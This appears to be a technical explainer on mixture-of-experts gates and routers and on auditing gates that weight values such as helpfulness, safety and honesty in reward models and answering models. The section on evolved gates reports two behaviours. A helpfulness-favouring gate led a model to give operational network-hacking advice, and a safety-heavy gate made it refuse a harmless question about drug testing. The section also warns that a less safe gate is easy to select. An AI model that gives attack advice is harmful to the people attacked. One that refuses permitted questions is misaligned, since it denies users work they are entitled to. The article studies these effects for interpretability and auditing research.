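# Inspecting the gates and routers that decide which values an AI model prioritizes

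## What gates and routers are, and what it takes to inspect one

A gate is a small neural network that takes a vector describing an input and outputs weights, usually summing to one, for combining several other components. A router is a gate that also selects which components run, choosing only those with the highest scores for each input. Engineers call the components experts, though an expert need not have a specialty a person would recognize. Both gates and routers come from the mixture-of-experts design, which Jacobs and colleagues proposed in 1991 and Shazeer and colleagues scaled up to very large networks in 2017, as Li (2026) recounts in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*.

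Some gates and routers control how an AI system trades one aim against another. For instance, a system that scores answers for both honesty and safety needs a rule for how much each score counts, and a gate can supply that rule. Inspecting the gate could then reveal the trade-off, but that depends on what the gate's outputs represent, which varies a good deal between systems.

### From scores to weights

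The standard recipe, which Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) write out in *GatePro*, has four steps. Call the input vector $x$ and give each of $N$ experts its own vector of learned numbers, $w_i$. The router multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results to get one score per expert:

$$\ell_i = w_i \cdot x$$

A top-k rule keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The softmax function then turns the surviving scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

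$$g_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{\ell_j}} \ \text{ for } i \in T, \quad g_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

A plain gate skips the selection, so that $T$ contains every expert.

In an example small enough to check by hand, the input is $x = (1, 2)$ and each of four experts outputs a single number.

| Expert | Learned vector | Score | Weight, all four running | Weight, top two only | Expert's output |
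|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 | −1 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

With all four experts running, the output is 2.28. With only the top two, and their weights rescaled to sum to 1, it is 1.92, because expert 3 no longer contributes. Some models instead keep the weights from the full softmax, which here would be 0.61 and 0.22, giving an output of 1.60. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) describes both variants as common. The difference matters for inspection because the rescaled weights, 0.73 and 0.27, would be the same whether the discarded experts scored just below the top two or far below them, so a useful log has to include the raw scores.

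The raw scores also give the routing margin, the distance between an expert's score and the score it needs to be selected. Expert 2 was selected with a margin of 0.5. If the second number of the input rises from 2 to just past 3, expert 3 replaces it, and the output jumps from about 2.52 to 3.24 (holding the experts' own outputs fixed), which doesn't happen with a plain gate.

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens (words or pieces of words) to the few experts that did well early in training, and the others get too few examples to improve. Developers therefore add load balancing. The older method adds a penalty to the training loss that grows when an expert both receives a large share of the tokens and has a high average routing probability. ElKady and colleagues point out that this penalty sends some tokens to experts that are not their best match. In the method described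 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each expert has a bias that training lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused. The router adds this bias to the score when it picks the top k but leaves it out when it computes the weights. That model also replaces softmax with a sigmoid, which squeezes each score separately into the range from 0 to 1. In the example, the sigmoid scores are 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27, so a bias of 0.2 on expert 3 would lift it past expert 2, and it would run with a weight of 0.41. The router would pick expert 3 over expert 2 because of the load on the experts during training, not because of anything about the token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same split between biased selection and unbiased weighting, so this complication applies to at least one recent model. Li also notes that an even load does not show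 that the experts have specialized.

### Four places where values get weighed, or might be

The clearest case is a gate inside a reward model, which scores responses to provide the training signal for another model. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a reward model called ArmoRM. It scores each response on 19 named qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a gate weights these scores and combines them into one number. The gate's only input is the prompt, so the weights are the same for every response to that prompt. Wang and colleagues wanted the weights to vary between prompts because safety should count heavily when a request is likely to draw out unsafe answers, but not when it asks for help with mathematics.

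Nobody tells such a gate what the right weights are. It learns them from pairwise preferences, that is, from records of which of two responses a judge preferred. The Bradley-Terry model converts the total scores of the chosen and the rejected response, $R_c$ and $R_r$, into a probability:

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_c}}{e^{R_c} + e^{R_r}}$$

Training adjusts the gate to make $-\log P$ small. Only the gap between the scores counts: a gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of one gives 73%. (Wang and colleagues also learn a single factor that multiplies both scores.)

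Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, response B scores 0.4 and 0.8, and the judge prefers B. Any weight on helpfulness below about 0.55 ranks B first, so the comparison only sets an upper limit on that weight. If the preferred response scores higher on both qualities, every weighting ranks the pair correctly, but the loss still falls as weight moves toward the quality with the wider gap. A large weight on safety may therefore mean only that the safety score was good at separating preferred from rejected answers to prompts of that kind, which is related to how much people care about safety but isn't the same thing.

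Routers inside the layers of a language model are far more numerous and do a different job. They save computation by letting the model hold many more parameters than it uses on any one token. In the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each layer of this kind has 384 experts, and the router picks six of them for a given token. One additional shared expert always runs. The router chooses again for every token at every such layer, so a short paragraph produces thousands of routing decisions. The experts have no labels. ElKady and colleagues stress that they are not predefined modules such as "the code expert"; any role an expert has develops during training.

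A request-level router sends each request to one of several complete models, for example to save money or to have a more restricted model handle a risky request. Each of those models can also contain token-level routers, as do the mixture-of-experts models named in the title of *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026).

In the remaining case, there is no gate to inspect. A chat model that has to choose between a kind answer and a frank one does so somewhere in its ordinary computation, and no single component outputs a weight for kindness. The training process may also lack a gate over values. When DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 on tasks that are hard to verify, it dropped reward models that output a single number and had the model itself judge responses against written rubrics. DeepSeek-V4 has many routers but no component whose stated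 purpose is to weigh one value against another.

A gate that weights named values is different from a router that only selects computation. DeepSeek-V4 contains an extreme example of such a router. In the first three mixture-of-experts layers of the larger model, a fixed hash function assigns experts according to the token's ID alone. Anyone with the function can predict every choice, but the choices contain no information about values or context. Learned routers do respond to context, and they could affect values without representing them. For example, if the experts that run on a dangerous request also happen to push the model toward refusing it, disturbing the routing will change how often the model refuses, even though no number in the router represents caution.

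### Reading, attributing, auditing

Reading a gate means recording its weights and interpreting them. Anyone who has the model's files can easily record the weights, but interpreting them is harder and depends on what they attach to. A weight of 0.6 is easier to interpret on ArmoRM's safety score, which has a label, than on expert 212, which has none. Even the labeled score is a learned prediction, though, and may be wrong. Reading one decision also doesn't reveal the gate's general policy. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library that does not reduce ArmoRM's gate to one summary direction, because the effective direction changes with the prompt and a single one would mislead.

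Attributing a decision means dividing responsibility for it among the features of the input. A linear router's scores can be divided exactly among the numbers in $x$. In the example above, expert 1's score of 2.0 comes entirely from the second number, and expert 3's score of 0.5 is −0.5 from the first number plus 1.0 from the second. But those numbers have no meaning on their own, since $x$ is the product of all the layers before it, so a satisfying attribution has to go back to words or concepts. ArmoRM's gate has three hidden layers, so even the division among its input numbers isn't exact. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known weaknesses of general-purpose attribution methods. Many of these methods extrapolate from the local slope of the model's response, which can be misleading. Near a top-k cutoff, for example, the slope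 misses the jump from 2.52 to 3.24. Methods that alter the input and observe the result can put a model in conditions that never occurred in training.

Auditing a gate means inspecting it from outside, without relying on the developer's word. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish black-box evaluation, which studies only inputs and outputs, from white-box evaluation, which looks at the internals. If the developer has published the model's weights, an outsider can log every routing decision, including the selection biases. If the model runs only as a paid service, an outsider normally can't see the routing weights, but may learn which model answered a request if the operator discloses it.

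### Observing and intervening

Most of the tools for this work operate on activations, the vectors a model computes internally for each token at each layer, such as the $x$ in the router formula. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from activations, using examples they have labeled, for instance as harmful or harmless. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate two-layer network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is an SAE feature. Many features match a recognizable concept, but a given concept may not have its own feature.

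Two further tools change the model while it runs. Ablation sets a component to zero, and steering adds something to an activation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes them in a line each, with $z_j$ for the strength of a feature, $d_j$ for its direction, $a$ for the activation and $\alpha$ for the size of the push:

$$z_j \leftarrow 0 \qquad\qquad a \leftarrow a + \alpha\, d_j$$

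With a router, researchers can do the same to an expert or to the routing weights, but the result depends on how they do it. In the four-expert example with the top-two rule, the output was 1.92. Setting expert 1's output to zero changes the total to −0.27. Barring the router from selecting expert 1 brings in expert 3 as a replacement and changes the total to 1.27. Both methods count as ablating expert 1, yet they produce outputs with opposite signs.

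The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Huang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) separates methods that localize from methods that steer. The more important difference is in what each kind of evidence lets a researcher conclude. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not produce the refusal, because something earlier could be causing both. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested, but this doesn't establish *the* mechanism of refusal. Saying that the model would have refused a particular prompt had the activation been different is a further, counterfactual claim, and it may not hold for other prompts.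 Routing logs, however complete, are observational evidence, like activations that predict refusal.

Interventions can also mislead. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, distinguish controlling a behavior through a feature from showing that the model itself uses that feature, because a large enough change to the feature may work through pathways that are normally inactive. They propose using only values the model reaches on natural inputs. A researcher copies the feature's value from an input that shows the behavior into a matched input that does not, and checks whether the behavior appears, then copies in the other direction and checks whether it disappears. A researcher could test a router the same way, by recording the routing weights on a request the model refuses and replaying them on a similar request it answers. This would be a fairer test than forcing all the weight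 onto an expert that normally gets 3%.

A null result also needs careful interpretation. Che and Li note that removing one component can leave a behavior intact when other components carry the same information. This is likely in mixture-of-experts models. Zheng and colleagues designed GatePro because routers often pick experts with overlapping functions for the same token. When they do, an expert could contribute to a refusal and still look irrelevant when a researcher removes it alone.

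## Gates that weight named values such as helpfulness and safety

ArmoRM's gate is the easiest of these to read. Each weight applies to a named score, and the final step is a sum that anyone can redo by hand. The weights can still mislead because of how the model calculates its total.

### How ArmoRM arrives at a score

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta. The model processes the prompt and response together, and a linear layer converts its activation at the last token into 19 objective scores. The researchers fitted that layer to ratings from eight datasets. The datasets used different scales, such as 0 to 4 and 1 to 10, so they rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. Five of the scores come from HelpSteer, which 200 people in the United States rated, and five from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Another five concern code. Of the other four,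 one is a safe-or-unsafe label and three are general quality ratings.

The gate's input is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which the model already computes. This vector passes through three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and a softmax turns the result into 19 weights, $g_1$ to $g_{19}$, that sum to one.

A correction for length comes next. Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores rise with verbosity, which is itself one of the 19. The gate can't cancel this tendency, because a softmax never outputs a negative weight. So they subtract some of the verbosity score $r_v$ from each score $r_i$, and the total $R$ is the weighted sum of what remains:

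$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i r_v, \qquad R = \sum_i g_i r_i' = \sum_i g_i r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big) r_v$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is set so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback data. Some correlation may remain on other kinds of prompts. The right-hand form of the equation contains a verbosity penalty that does not appear among the gate's outputs, so someone who reads only those outputs will miss it.

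Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten datasets of preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping everything else frozen. Because the 19 scores stay frozen, this training can change how much the honesty score counts but not what it measures. A factor that starts at 100 multiplies both responses' weighted sums. At that value, a gap of 0.01 between the sums gives a 73% probability that the response with the higher sum is preferred.

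On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it started from. To measure the gate's contribution, Wang and colleagues trained a version with one fixed set of weights for all prompts, which scored 84.9. The gate helped most on difficult chat comparisons, where it raised accuracy from 62.3% to 76.8%, and on reasoning, where it raised accuracy from 92.5% to 97.3%. It raised accuracy on safety only from 90.2% to 92.2%, and lowered it on easy chat from 99.4% to 96.9%.

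The argument for a gate was based on safety, but most of the benchmark gains came from other areas. The paper reports no weights for individual prompts or types of prompt, so it doesn't show whether the safety weight rises when it should.

### Weight and contribution

Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while response B scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the gate puts 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, A wins by 0.76 to 0.42. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, B wins by 0.72 to 0.41. The result flips at a helpfulness weight of about 0.54, where A's lead of 0.6 on helpfulness and B's lead of 0.7 on safety are equal after weighting.

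What settles a comparison is each weight multiplied by the difference in scores:

$$R_A - R_B = \sum_i g_i \,(r_i^A - r_i^B)$$

Each term of this sum is one objective's contribution. An objective can have a large weight but contribute little. Suppose response C, which scores 0.88 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, replaces B, and the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2. C then beats A by 0.80 to 0.76. Helpfulness has four times the weight of safety, but A and C have nearly the same helpfulness score, so helpfulness adds only 0.016 to A's side, while safety adds 0.06 to C's. Someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that helpfulness had decided the comparison.

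Responses A, B and C all get the same weights because they answer the same prompt. The weights can help explain why two responses would swap ranks under a different prompt, but they can't explain on their own why one response beat another. Wang and colleagues had this second kind of explanation in mind when they imagined a reward model whose score for a response came 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. Calculating those percentages requires the response's score on each value as well as the gate's weights.

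The verbosity correction makes the difference larger. Suppose A is long and B is short, with verbosity scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the gate weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the coefficient on verbosity is −(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1), or −0.34.

| Score | Coefficient | A minus B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.80 | +0.6 | +0.48 |
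| Safety | 0.20 | −0.7 | −0.14 |
| Verbosity | −0.34 | +0.6 | −0.20 |
| Total | | | +0.14 |

Verbosity takes more off A's lead than safety does, even though the gate gave it no weight at all.

Score scales cause a similar problem. If every helpfulness score in the example were half as large, the flip would happen at a helpfulness weight of 0.70 instead of 0.54, even though no one's priorities had changed. Putting all of ArmoRM's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 helps, but scores can still vary more on some values than on others. If nearly all responses scored between 0.7 and 0.9 for coherence while safety scores covered most of the range, equal weights would give safety far more influence.

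Gate weights are also hard to interpret when scores move together. ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores, one from HelpSteer and one from UltraFeedback, and Wang and colleagues note that HelpSteer's correctness closely resembles UltraFeedback's truthfulness. They kept such pairs separate because different judges had rated them under different rubrics. But if two scores always agreed, weights of 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 0 and 0.8 would all give the same total, so the preference data could not determine the split. A weight near zero on honesty might only mean that the gate weighted truthfulness instead. Adding up the contributions of similar scores partly avoids this problem.

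All of these problems could affect an example in ArmoRM's model card, RLHFlow's *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*. The example code prints the three coefficients largest in magnitude for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". They are code complexity at 0.199, verbosity at −0.109, and instruction following at 0.079.

A request for synonyms has nothing to do with code, but the code-complexity score may track something useful about short factual answers, or it may stand in for other scores that correlate with it. The coefficient alone isn't enough to tell which. The list of three also doesn't cover much of the gate's weight. If the correction only subtracts verbosity, as in the formula, code complexity and instruction following together hold 0.28 of the weight and the other 17 objectives share the remaining 0.72.

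The same example provides a small check on the scores. Human raters had given the response 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM's predictions, converted back to the same 0-to-4 scale, were 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. All five are too low, by 0.1 to 0.7 points, and errors in the scores carry over into the contributions.

Anyone can do all of this without the developers' help because the model is free to download. The last step is arithmetic, so they can also calculate exactly how a ranking would change under different weights. For aggregate analyses, however, the *reward-lens* library averages the 19 scoring directions, which is equivalent to giving every objective a weight of 1/19, or 0.053. For the synonym prompt, that would understate the weight on code complexity almost fourfold and give verbosity the wrong sign. The library also provides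 the 19 directions separately.

Few reward models offer as much to inspect as ArmoRM. Of the five models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests for social bias, only ArmoRM has named objective scores and a gate to combine them.

### Experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

A gate in a reward model influences behavior indirectly, by shaping the training of another model. Some researchers have instead put a gate inside the model that writes the answers, where it mixes the outputs of sub-networks, each trained toward one value. These outputs are vectors that later layers process, so no simple calculation like the one for A and B gives the point at which the answer would change.

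Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, present TrinityX, a system of this kind. They trained three small add-on modules for Llama-2 7B, an older Meta model, without changing the model's own weights. They trained the helpfulness module on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. For harmlessness they used safe answers from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers about 14 kinds of harm, and for honesty they used TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out popular falsehoods.

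At each feed-forward layer, a shared router computes a linear score $z_i$ for each expert from the current activation. The router's probability $\pi_i$ is then multiplied by a fixed importance weight $\gamma_i$, and the product $\alpha_i$ scales the expert's output $y_i$:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i/0.7}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/0.7}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \pi_i \gamma_i, \qquad y = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i$$

The router's probabilities alone don't show each expert's final weight. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the fixed weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the first expert gets two-thirds of the total weight.

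The paper is also inconsistent about what goes into this calculation. In its method section, the router takes a 4,096-number activation as input, but the list of settings says the experts take 500 word-frequency features. The method section calculates the importance weights from each module's similarity to a reference vector, whereas in the settings they start at 1 and are updated according to each expert's loss. Kashyap and colleagues also add the entropy of the router's probabilities to the loss, and write that this encourages diversity among the experts. Because training minimizes the loss, this term does the opposite and pushes the router to put all its weight on one expert. If the code follows the formula, a confident routing decision may be partly a result of this term. An auditor would have to start by checking the code, which is public.

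A successor system, AlignX, separates the gate from the mixture even further. In Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, the gate is again a softmax over three experts, with the activation for the user's query as its input. Its probabilities rank the experts, but the final mixture depends on a separate calibration score:

$$s_a = 0.6\,\frac{\log N_a}{\log(1/\varepsilon)} + 0.4\, c_a, \qquad \hat{s}_a = \frac{e^{s_a}}{\sum_b e^{s_b}}$$

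Here $N_a$ is the number of clusters found in expert $a$'s activations, $\varepsilon$ is a resolution setting of 0.05, and $c_a$ measures how similar the activations within each cluster are. The weights $\hat{s}_a$ blend the experts' outputs. Neither $N_a$ nor $c_a$ measures helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. The formula also tends to produce nearly even weights. If one expert's activations form ten clusters and the other two experts' form two each, with equal $c_a$, the weights are 0.41, 0.30 and 0.30. Someone reading a log of the gate's probabilities could see a value near 1 for the honesty expert when the actual blend was close to even.

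Both papers evaluate their systems mainly on benchmarks. They report a win rate for helpfulness, the percentage of answers that a classifier marks as unsafe, and, for honesty, the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. On Llama-2 7B, the full TrinityX system had a win rate of 96.75% and an honesty score of 98.66, compared with 91.15% and 91.10 for AlignX. H³Fusion, an earlier mixture of the same three values, had 80.00% and 41.73. The percentage of unsafe answers barely differed, at 30.03% for TrinityX, 29.35% for AlignX and 28.80% for H³Fusion, so on this base model neither newer system gave safer answers than H³Fusion.

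Some of the reported gains have little to do with a gate. The 171.5% improvement in win rate in the AlignX abstract matches the gain from 13.79% to 37.45% between two versions without the expert mixture. The word "calibrated" in both mixtures' names can also mislead, because the papers' calibration measures compare confidence with correctness and don't test whether the router chose the right expert. Without examples in the prompt, TrinityX had a calibration error of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.4988. A system that always had 50% confidence and was right half the time would score almost the same, 0 and 0.5, using the two-outcome form of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

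Both papers report the gates' decisions only in aggregate plots, which show how active each expert is on each dataset and for each type of query. Kashyap and colleagues take the pattern in AlignX's plots as confirmation that the type of query drives the choice of expert. That may be right, but Alpaca instructions, BeaverTails questions and TruthfulQA questions differ in subject and style as well as in the value they are supposed to test, so a gate could tell them apart without representing any value. Even if a gate always sent honesty questions to the honesty expert, that wouldn't establish that this expert makes the answers honest.

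### Does the honesty expert carry honesty?

Both papers contain some evidence about whether the value names are accurate, though neither presents it that way. Each reports how a model performs on all three measures after fine-tuning for one value at a time. If the names were accurate, each version should do best on the measure for the value it was tuned on.

| System and base model | Fine-tuned for | Win rate (%) | Unsafe answers (%) | Honesty score |
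|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrinityX, Llama-2 7B | Helpfulness | 88.98 | 33.33 | 40.65 |
| | Harmlessness | 81.50 | 23.10 | 80.17 |
| | Honesty | 85.51 | 2.13 | 63.01 |
| AlignX, DeepSeek-7B | Helpfulness | 84.95 | 35.70 | 89.10 |
| | Harmlessness | 87.85 | 33.15 | 80.65 |
| | Honesty | 86.90 | 31.22 | 84.00 |

With TrinityX on Llama-2 7B, fine-tuning for honesty gave by far the fewest unsafe answers, and fine-tuning for harmlessness gave the best honesty score. With AlignX on DeepSeek-7B, a version trained for something else got the best result on every measure, although most of the gaps are only a few points. But on Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and DeepSeek-7B, TrinityX's honesty version did have the best honesty score. It also had the best win rate and the fewest unsafe answers, so its training seems to have been better in general, not just for honesty.

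A direct test would switch off only the honesty expert and check whether honesty falls while the other two measures hold steady. Neither paper reports such a test. In the closest experiment, Kashyap and colleagues replaced TrinityX's specialized modules with conventional fine-tuning. In the version with both of their extra training penalties, replacing the modules raised the honesty score from 78.44 to 93.91, but also raised the rate of unsafe answers from 22.91% to 30.19%. The paper's text presents the change in the honesty score as a benefit of having the modules, which is the reverse of what its table shows.

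TruthfulQA tests whether answers are accurate, not whether they match what the model internally represents as true. The training and test questions also came from two halves of the same set. TrinityX on Llama-2 7B scored 98.66 on TruthfulQA but 66.08 on HoneSet, a separate benchmark of 930 queries about staying honest while being helpful. AlignX seems to hold up better on HoneSet, but its DeepSeek-7B results include the same two figures, 27.95% unsafe and 93.25 for honesty, on both benchmarks, which may be a copying error. On the whole, the published results don't support reading the weight on an expert named "honest" as a measure of how much honesty counts.

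### A gate at every layer

Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, also mix experts inside the answering model, but they let the mixture change from layer to layer. Their experts are LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen model. They trained each one with reinforcement learning toward a single reward, such as helpfulness or safety. At layer $\ell$, a small two-layer network takes the output of the attention step, $h^{(\ell)}$, and computes a weight for each expert. The layer's output is the frozen network's output plus the weighted additions $\Delta_i$:

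$$\lambda^{(\ell)} = \text{entmax}\big(\text{MLP}(h^{(\ell)})\big), \qquad o^{(\ell)} = \text{FFN}(h^{(\ell)}) + \sum_i \lambda_i^{(\ell)} \Delta_i^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell)})$$

The entmax function resembles softmax, except that it can output an exact zero. How readily it does so depends on a setting, which is 1.2 in the published configuration. At that value, with two experts, the weaker one gets a weight of zero when their scores are at least 5 apart. At a gap of 5, softmax would still give it about 0.7%. The difference is small but useful for inspection, because a zero means that an expert added nothing at that layer for that token. A weight above zero is harder to interpret because, as with ArmoRM, its effect depends on what it multiplies. Here it multiplies a vector that may be large or small and may or may not affect later layers.

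Kong and colleagues use the user's preference between helpfulness and safety to select a gate, not as an input to the gate. For this two-way trade-off, they start from 20 random gates and combine and mutate them over 30 generations, testing each generation on a fresh batch of prompts. They keep a set of gates that together cover as wide a range of trade-offs as possible. When a user states a preference, the system selects the gate in the set with the best record for that preference. An auditor would therefore have to record both the selected gate and the weights it produced.

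An experiment by Kong and colleagues makes it hard to treat an expert's weight as the importance of the value it is named after. For many prompts, they tried a dense grid of expert weights and noted which earned the highest reward under a given preference. Setting the weights equal to the preference, the obvious choice, usually did worse. For a user who cares equally about helpfulness and safety, equal weights scored 0.58, while the best weights for each prompt scored 0.65. Even for a user who cares *only* about helpfulness, the helpfulness expert alone scored 0.68, against a best possible 0.73. So the safety expert, or a mixture with it, sometimes produces the answer that the helpfulness reward rates higher. The best scores are upper limits, since finding them requires checking the rewards first.

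On the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, the evolved gates earned an average preference-weighted reward of 0.776 with Llama-2 7B, compared with 0.750 for Rewarded Soups, an earlier method that blends the experts in fixed proportions. Kong and colleagues also tested a gate that used the same weights at every layer, and it also scored 0.750. On a second base model, Qwen2-7B, using separate weights for each layer raised the score only from 0.804 to 0.806, though it still reached a somewhat wider range of trade-offs.

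Swapping one evolved gate for another while keeping the experts and the prompt the same gives the most direct evidence in this group of papers that a gate can control a value trade-off. When asked how to hack a computer network, the system gave operational advice with the gate that most favored the helpfulness reward. With a balanced gate it refused and suggested legitimate resources on network security, and with the gate that most favored safety it refused flatly. One gate of this last type also led the system to refuse a harmless question about what drug testing is. Kong and colleagues warn that someone with access to the experts and the set of gates could select a less safe configuration with little effort.

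The names of the rewards may also be misleading here. The hacking advice scored 0.91 out of 1 on the helpfulness reward, but when Kong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the same answer, it rated the helpfulness at 0.45. None of the experts has honesty as its objective. The closest objective is faithfulness in a news-summary task, which rewards summaries that avoid invented content.

Kong and colleagues report rewards, ranges of trade-offs and sample answers, but not the weights that the evolved gates produced. They suggest that separate weights for each layer help because early layers handle syntax and later ones handle meaning, with different mixtures suiting each. Without the weights, this remains a conjecture. Checking it would mean logging the weights for every layer and token. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, so a 200-token answer involves 6,400 separate mixtures of experts.

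## Gates over preference components that nobody labeled

ArmoRM's named scores depend on separate ratings for each quality, which are expensive to collect. Most preference data records only which of two responses someone chose. Several research groups have trained reward models that learn a set of experts and a gate over them from these choices alone. The learned experts are identified only by number, so an auditor has to work out afterwards what each one represents.

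### Learning several sets of preferences from plain choices

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, built a model of this kind because people disagree. Suppose half of all users prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and the other half prefer it 10% of the time. A single reward model does best by predicting 50%, which is wrong for everyone. Shen and colleagues instead assume $K$ hidden groups of people, each with its own reward function $r_k$. From the prompt $x$, a gate estimates how much weight $\pi_k(x)$ each group should get. The model's probability for a recorded choice, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, is a weighted average of the groups' Bradley-Terry probabilities. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that average over the dataset $D$:

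$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

If the gate has no information about the user, the average over the two groups is still 50%, so the mixture alone doesn't settle the disagreement. But the model now contains two separate reward functions, and the gate can favor one of them once it has more information.

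This loss also allows experts to score the same pair of responses differently. Suppose two experts have equal weights, and one scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one while the other scores it 5 points below. A loss on their average score would push both toward the chosen response, with a gradient of 0.37 each. Under the mixture loss, the gradient on the second expert is only 0.007, so it can keep favoring the rejected response and fit other people's choices.

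Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, a different group from ArmoRM's developers, use the same loss for the study that makes up most of this section. To score a single response, their model takes a weighted average of the experts' scores:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

Training therefore averages probabilities, while the finished model averages scores, and the two averages can favor different responses. If the two experts in the example had weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the averaged probability would favor the chosen response at 57%, but the averaged score would favor the rejected one by 0.2 points.

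Both groups froze an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters and trained only the experts and a gate. Each expert is a single linear layer on the reward model's activations, and the gate has one hidden layer of 128 units. These parts are small enough that training them and logging every weight takes little compute.

Shen and colleagues show that unlabeled experts can acquire opposed preferences. They tested ten experts on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset in which the better response depends on the criterion. One expert picked the right response in 100% of the test pairs for clarity but only 33% of those for creativity. Another scored 90% for creativity and 28% for clarity. Such a split is likely on RPR because its creators designed the preferences to reverse. The contrasts were milder on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, where all five experts scored between 64%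 and 83% for helpfulness and between 83% and 93% for verbosity. In both cases Shen and colleagues used labeled test pairs to match experts to criteria, and an auditor without such labels would have only the gate as evidence.

MiCRo's gate isn't much help for this, because its training includes a penalty that pushes the weights toward equality. Shen and colleagues added the penalty to stop one expert from dominating.

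### Three additions to the training loss

Wang and colleagues wanted to know what the experts in such models represent, and whether the answer depends on the architecture or on how researchers train it. They kept the architecture and the data fixed and compared three training objectives: the mixture loss alone (the conventional model), MiCRo's version, and a version with three added terms, which they call sparse MoE. All three terms come from earlier work on interpretability and mixtures of experts:

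$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{H(\pi(x))}{\log K}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = -\frac{H(\bar{\pi})}{\log K}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{diverse}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)^2$$

$H$ is entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal and zero when one expert has all the weight. Dividing by $\log K$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

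The sparsity term penalizes spreading a single prompt's weight across experts. For a question about how many electrons an atomic shell can hold, the trained gate put 0.967 on one of five experts and 0.025 on another. The normalized entropy of these weights is about 0.10, compared with 1 for five equal weights.

The balance term rewards high entropy in $\bar{\pi}$, the average of the weights over a batch of prompts. A gate can satisfy both terms by sending each prompt to one expert but different prompts to different experts.

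The diversity term penalizes any two experts whose judgments rise and fall together across a batch. Expert $k$'s judgment is $\Delta_k$, the gap between its scores for the chosen and the rejected response. In the controlled test below, Wang and colleagues multiplied the three terms by 0.5, 0.5 and 2 before adding them to the mixture loss.

Single training runs with different combinations of the three terms show why the model needs all of them. With the sparsity term alone, the gate sent every prompt to the same expert. Adding the balance term spread the prompts out, but the experts' judgments still had a correlation of 0.78, so the choice of expert made little difference. Adding the diversity term at full strength brought the correlation down to 0.01.

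### Coherence: which prompts each expert receives

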